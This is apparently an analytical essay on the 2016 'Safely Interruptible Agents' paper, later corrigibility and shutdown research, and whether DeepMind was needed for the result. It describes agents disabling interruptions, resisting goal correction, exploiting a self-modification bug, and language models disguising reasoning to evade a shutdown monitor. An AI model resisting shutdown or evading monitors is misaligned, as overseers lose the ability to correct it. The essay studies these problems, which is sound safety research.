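The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that lower-ranked scores can't outweigh higher-ranked ones. For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1, the weights might be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, a difference of 20 after multiplying by the weight of 10. The agent could gain at most 19 by acting without permission (12 from the score for truth, 5 from the score for irreversible effects and 2 from the task), so it always waits.

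Nayebi also allows for mistakes in learning the scores and in planning. His bound on the chance of a failure in a single round is 3.2 times the combined error, given these weights and a requirement that any irreversible effect subtract at least half a point before weighting. A combined error of 0.01 would allow failures in up to 3.2% of rounds. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and build other agents, but proves that no general method can determine whether a hacked agent will stay corrigible.

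An agent that waits is not necessarily beneficial, so Nayebi draws on Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) for a further guarantee. They found that the human does not lose on average if three conditions hold: the agent shuts down when told to, the human tells it to whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping does no harm on average.

This design avoids the weakness of the off-switch game because the agent waits even when it is certain that it is right. The drawback is that it would also wait for the toddler. And because waiting itself earns the agent its highest score, much of the difficulty moves into training it to recognise what counts as waiting or as keeping the switch usable. Nayebi accepts this and calls it an ordinary machine learning problem, but Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering suggest that it may not be.

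Benavoli and colleagues, of Trinity College Dublin and the Dalle Molle institute in Lugano, reached a similar ranking by a different route. Suppose a robot places a fixed value on being switched off, added to the value of its task. It will switch itself off without being told if the fixed value is too high, and resist if it is too low. The value must therefore depend on what the human has said. Even then, any finite value can fail, because a robot that values obeying at 100 will disobey for a task worth 101.

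They conclude that obedience must be worth infinitely more than the task, which means giving up the usual assumption that enough of a small good can outweigh a large one. The robot would compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. They suggest that a language model could rank its developer's standing instructions above its users' requests in the same way. They concede that such preferences are hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

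A strict ranking can also have strange effects when the robot is uncertain. If no amount of work makes up for the slightest increase in the chance of disobeying, the robot should stop working and spend all its time checking that it hasn't missed an instruction. Nayebi's finite weights reduce this problem, but only because he limits how much the task can be worth.

Thornley recommends giving the agent incomplete preferences, whereas Benavoli and colleagues recommend that the agent allow for incomplete preferences in the human. People who have to choose between two answers they can't compare may choose differently the next time, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will take them to be less rational than they are.

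### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, proposes a method closer to the one in the 2016 paper. Hudson's method gives the agent an easy way to refuse a shutdown but makes refusing unattractive.

The trip through DeepMind's off-switch room illustrates this. Suppose, as before, that the direct route earns 40 without an interruption but −30 on average once the chance of interruption is included, and that the detour to disable the interruption earns 36. If the agent can refuse to shut down without penalty, it no longer needs the detour, because going directly and refusing earns 40. Hudson then gives the agent, for each action, the reward the agent predicts it would earn if it refused, even if it accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. The direct route now earns 40 and the detour 36, and accepting earns slightly more than refusing, so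 the agent goes directly and accepts any shutdown.

The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses an action and places no value on anything afterwards, so it has no reason to protect its future. Hudson tested the method in simple grids and on language models, changing only the instructions for the latter. The method greatly reduced how often the language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

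This method's central prediction is much like the estimate that makes Q-learning safely interruptible, since both measure what an action would be worth if nobody interfered. The method may therefore share a fault with utility indifference. An agent that values its actions as if it will not be shut down seems to have no reason to make the heavy machinery in Soares and colleagues' example stop safely, unless its original goal already gives it one.

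### How the later work uses the 2016 paper

| Work | First appeared | Use of the 2016 paper | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | November 2016 | Cite it as complementary | What the agent prefers |
| Thornley | March 2024 | Lists it among earlier papers on shutdown | What the agent prefers |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | 2025 | Claims to generalise its discussion | What the agent prefers, allowing for errors in learning |
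| Hudson | October 2025 | Treats it as an earlier method with narrower scope | What the agent's rewards favour |
| Benavoli and colleagues | December 2025 | Use the term "interruptibility" | What the agent prefers, and how it learns what people prefer |
| Thorstad | June 2026 | Lists it among arguments that shutdown need not be difficult | What the agent prefers |

None of these researchers needed the 2016 proofs, and none studied how repeated interruptions distort an agent's estimates. An agent could have the preferences Thornley recommends and still learn to stay indoors. When the operator brings the warehouse robot in from the rain, the interruption doesn't shorten the robot's life, but if the robot learns with Sarsa, its estimate of the value of going outside still falls.

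## Would the result have come without DeepMind?

The argument that *Safely Interruptible Agents* needed DeepMind has four premises:

- The result needed the theory of learning agents.
- Armstrong's work at Oxford had produced no such result in six years.
- Orseau supplied the theory.
- He did so because DeepMind employed him.

The opposing argument is that academics would soon have reached the result anyway. It has three premises:

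- The mathematical tools were public by 2011.
- The problem was public by 2015.
- Several university groups had the skill and the interest to solve it.

Most of these premises are at least partly true, but neither set is enough to establish its conclusion.

### The case that the paper needed DeepMind

The result needed some theory of learning agents, but reinforcement learning specialists already knew most of it. Only the theorem about the ideal agent drew on a field with very few researchers, and the paper's central finding doesn't depend on that theorem.

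Armstrong went six years without a result, but he didn't turn to learning agents until the last two years or so. His 2010 report was about editing a utility function. If a researcher had a 20% chance of solving the problem each year, six years of failure would happen only 26% of the time and would suggest that Armstrong lacked something. Two years of failure would suggest very little, because it would happen 64% of the time.

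Armstrong also had plenty of ideas. MIRI sponsored him to go on a solitary retreat to think about how to control AI, and he came back with 16 new proposals "of varying usefulness and polish".

Armstrong's later description of the result is better evidence that he needed help. In a paper on indifference methods, Armstrong (2017) grouped the 2016 result with his own work of 2010 and 2015, and wrote that all these methods rely on fairly simple manipulations of an agent's reward. That fits his earlier work, but the 2016 method changes the agent's behaviour and leaves its reward alone. If he still thought of all these methods in terms of reward a year and a half later, he might not have thought of changing the behaviour instead by himself. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on a loosely worded sentence in an introduction.

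Orseau probably supplied the theory of ideal agents, but it is less clear who supplied the rest. Armstrong's example of the bias from deleting episodes uses the same kind of estimates as Q-learning, and he was preparing a paper on off-policy Monte Carlo methods at about the same time. So he could do this kind of analysis by the time "Safely Interruptible Agents" was finished, but he may have learned it from Orseau.

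The premise about Orseau's employment is the weakest. He and Ring had won prizes at conferences on artificial general intelligence in 2011 and 2012, while he was working in Paris. By September 2013 he was finishing a paper with Lattimore and Hutter on an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. An earlier version could mistake noise for information, and might watch television static forever. The new one was meant to work in any computable environment, including ones with true randomness.

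His interest in everyday algorithms may not have come from DeepMind either. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he contrasted Q-learning with methods that build a model of the world. He also called reinforcement learning very promising because its researchers look for the most general methods that are still practical.

Joining DeepMind brought Orseau closer to Armstrong. The DeepMind address on the paper is in central London, an easy train journey from Oxford, so they could have met more often than if Orseau had stayed in Paris. But distance had not stopped him from collaborating before. While in Paris, he had worked with Ring, near Lugano, and with Hutter's group in Australia.

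### The case that academics would have got there

The tools for the Q-learning and Sarsa results had been public since 2000. Any specialist could have used them in the following 16 years to show that interruptions don't distort Q-learning, but nobody seems to have done so. Researchers lacked a reason to ask the question, which weakens the argument that the result would have come without DeepMind because the tools were public.

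By 2015 some people had a reason to work on interruptibility. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) collected one forum's posts on corrigibility and utility indifference as of 21 March that year. Both subjects concern an agent's goals, and somebody still had to turn them into a question about what an agent learns from repeated interruptions. Machine learning researchers were best equipped to do that, but in the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness" of such problems among them in general.

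That was beginning to change, with or without DeepMind, as people who worried about off switches started talking to people who knew how programs learn. The June 2016 newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished mentions MIRI's new research programme, which was oriented towards machine learning, and a series of talks that MIRI and Armstrong's institute had started on making AI reliable and beneficial. Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the off-switch game, was among the first speakers, along with Francesca Rossi, Tom Dietterich and Alan Fern.

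The question could also have come from robotics. Orseau and Armstrong cite a 2014 overview by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda of ways to keep a robot from damaging itself or its surroundings while it learns by trial and error. Roboticists sometimes have to stop a robot in the middle of a task, and one who had never heard of corrigibility might have noticed that the robot was learning from the interruptions.

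The claim about several university groups is harder to defend, because the obvious examples are not independent of the paper. The EPFL group plainly had the skill, but El Mhamdi and colleagues took their interruption scheme and their repair for Sarsa from the 2016 paper, so their work is an extension rather than a second discovery. The Berkeley group had the skill and an interest of its own, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2016 result and were working on a different question. The remaining candidate is Hutter's group in Canberra.

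### How close others were in 2016

The closest thing to simultaneous work appeared in May 2016, the month the conference accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would want to. All four authors, including Hutter, were at the Australian National University.

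One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that counts every situation as perfect. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it judges the future.

Suppose the agent expects 0.5 points per move from good play, and each later move counts for 90% as much as the one before, so playing on is worth 5 points. The agent can use the bug without losing the present move, but afterwards it will stop trying to win and never score another point by its original goal.

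| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how its later self will play | 0.5 | Leaves the bug alone |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its later self will play as it does now | 5 | Doesn't care either way |

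The ignorant agent closely resembles the ideal agent in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which also assumes that it will choose all its later actions itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this assumption as a fault, because an agent that can't foresee the effects of changing its own program may damage it by accident. Orseau and Armstrong used much the same assumption to make an agent indifferent to its stop button. So by May 2016 the Canberra group had proved, for a related problem, that an agent that doesn't account for changes to its policy is indifferent to them.

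But they had not found the 2016 result. Their agents already know what each change to their program will do, and they leave agents that have to learn this to later work. They mention Q-learning and Sarsa only to explain that these algorithms' ordinary learning updates don't count as self-modification. Their conclusion about corrigibility is also discouraging. The realistic agent, the only one of the three they consider safe when it can modify itself, will resist designers who try to correct its goal.

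The paper was not independent of Orseau either. It grew out of one of MIRI's MIRIx workshops, its model of self-modification is similar to the one he had developed with Ring, and the authors thank him for comments on a draft. The paper is evidence that the Canberra group might have found the result without DeepMind, but much weaker evidence that they would have found it without Orseau.

The Canberra paper also suggests that DeepMind had an influence beyond employing Orseau. Everitt and colleagues hope their theory will be useful because engineers build many general AI systems around reinforcement learning, and they cite DeepMind's Atari and Go programs as examples. Those successes gave theorists a reason to care about how learning agents behave. Theorists would still have had that reason if DeepMind had never hired Orseau, but if the company had never existed, fewer people might have thought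 the question worth asking.

Armstrong's posts about Q-learning and deleted episodes are even weaker evidence of a second discovery. They use the definition of safe interruptibility from his work with Orseau, so they belong to the same project.

### How often somebody else finds the same thing

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery separately. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A database in which biologists record the structures of proteins gives a similar figure, 2.9%.

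Clancy converts such figures into the chance that someone else would publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. At 2.5% a year, the chance is about 12% within five years and 40% within twenty. But ideas that look important beforehand attract more researchers, and if their rate is 10% a year, the chance rises to 41% within five years and 88% within twenty.

These rates measure rediscovery by other people, so they apply only if neither Orseau nor Armstrong had written the paper. The right rate for their result probably lies between the two. The small but growing community around MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could see that the problem mattered, but most people who could have solved it were not working on it. The estimate is crude, because the rate may change over time and most of the data come from other sciences. Still, it is some evidence against assuming that, because the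 proof is short, somebody else would have found the result within a year or two.

Nobody has rediscovered the result since 2016, but that doesn't mean much either. Clancy points out that the people most capable of making a discovery independently are also likely to hear about it once it is public, and then they have no reason to look for it. The EPFL group is a good example.

### Four alternatives

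The table gives estimated chances of a comparable result by the middle of 2021, five years after the paper appeared. A comparable result means the central finding about off-policy learning, with or without the ideal agent. The figures are judgements, not calculations. In all but the last row, DeepMind exists but has no part in the paper.

| Alternative | Chance by mid-2021 | Delay if it came | Confidence in the estimate |
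|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau at a university, with Armstrong still at Oxford | 75% | Up to two years | Moderate |
| Armstrong working alone | 40% | One to three years | Low |
| Academic decision theorists alone | 10% | Three years or more | Fairly high |
| Google without DeepMind | 10% | Two years or more | Low |

If Orseau had stayed at a university, he and Armstrong would probably have found each other anyway. Both had links to MIRI. They also had a link through Leike, who was working with Orseau on Thompson sampling and moved from Canberra to Armstrong's institute in 2016. The main doubts are whether Orseau would have had the time, with students to teach, and whether he would have chosen this project. He might also have written a different paper, perhaps one mostly about ideal agents that mentioned Q-learning only briefly.

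Specialists would have read the paper even without DeepMind's name on it. MIRI announced it on 1 June 2016 as work on "error-tolerant agent designs", before most of the newspaper stories, and Yudkowsky valued it for treating part of corrigibility from a machine-learning point of view. But newspapers would probably have ignored a proof by two academics, and that might have affected later research too. El Mhamdi and colleagues mention the newspaper coverage in their opening paragraph, so the EPFL group may have first heard of the problem that way.

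Working alone, Armstrong would have had to notice that a program learning from reward can pick up a bias from its interruptions, and that an interruption can count as a change in the agent's own behaviour. He could then have found most of the proof for Q-learning in a textbook. MIRI's turn towards machine learning would have pushed him in that direction. In February 2017 he needed only a short post to explain the off-policy result in terms of compensatory rewards, but by then he already knew the answer.

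Without DeepMind, Stuart Armstrong would probably have covered Q-learning and perhaps Sarsa, and left out the ideal agent. The result would have reached much the same readers as his earlier work on indifference, which the press had largely ignored. This is a low-confidence estimate because it depends so much on whether one person happened to have the right idea.

The decision theorists are a much less likely source, because they study what agents prefer and not how agents learn. They had no reason to prove the 2016 result again once it was public, but they have also shown little interest in related questions that Orseau and Armstrong left open, such as whether policy search can be made safe. If they had found the result, philosophers and safety researchers would have discussed it, but it would hardly have made the newspapers.

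The estimate would be higher for universities as a whole, because Hutter's group and other specialists in reinforcement learning were much better placed than the decision theorists. With them included, the chance of a result by 2021 without Orseau, Armstrong or DeepMind might be 30%, towards the upper end of the range implied by Clancy's figures.

Even without DeepMind, Google certainly employed people who could have written the proof. It is less clear that any of them would have thought of the question. The ethics board that came with DeepMind suggests that Google's interest in AI safety came at least partly from DeepMind, and Armstrong's remark about machine learning researchers probably applied to many of Google's. But he was speaking about the whole field in a press announcement, so it is weak evidence about Google in particular.

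If Armstrong had wanted an industry partner, he might just as well have found one at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a research associate at Armstrong's institute, had joined OpenAI as an intern by June 2016.

Google without DeepMind is also the only one of these alternatives in which newspaper coverage might have been much the same. A button to stop a Google robot would have made a good story whichever Google laboratory had written the paper. But DeepMind's victory at Go had made the subject topical, so without DeepMind there might have been fewer stories.

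### Judging a laboratory by one paper

If Orseau would probably have written something similar at a university, DeepMind deserves little counterfactual credit for the theorem. That alone wouldn't mean the company did little for safety.

The paper does show that by 2016 DeepMind was willing to pay a researcher to work on off switches, to let him publish the results with an outside institute, and to have its name on them. This is worth knowing about the company, but DeepMind gave up little, since the work took some of one employee's time and revealed nothing about its products.

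The paper is not evidence of how carefully DeepMind builds and tests its own systems, because none of those systems appears in it. A company could publish excellent theorems about interruption and still release an agent that nobody had tried to interrupt, or it could test its agents thoroughly and publish nothing.

People still discuss "Safely Interruptible Agents" partly because newspapers made it famous, so it isn't a fair sample of DeepMind's safety research. It is also unusually easy to imagine the paper being written without the company. DeepMind's share in *AI Safety Gridworlds* was probably larger, because building and running the tests took engineering as well as theory.

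A complete list of papers would not show the effects of hiring. When a company recruits someone who already works on safety, it gains papers that a university might otherwise have produced, so its contribution is only what the researcher does there and would not have done elsewhere. For Orseau, that might include the experiments, the monthly seminars with Armstrong's institute and the colleagues he interested in the problem, all of which are harder to count than theorems. DeepMind was also making learning agents more capable, which made it more urgent to know how they would react to being stopped.

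Armstrong said in the joint announcement that DeepMind was "at the cutting edge" of AI safety. He was well placed to know, but he had co-written the paper with one of its researchers, so his praise doesn't settle the matter. Better evidence of the company's record would be how much of its staff and money it has given to safety, whether its engineers changed how they train agents because of what the safety researchers found, and whether it has ever delayed a product because of those findings.
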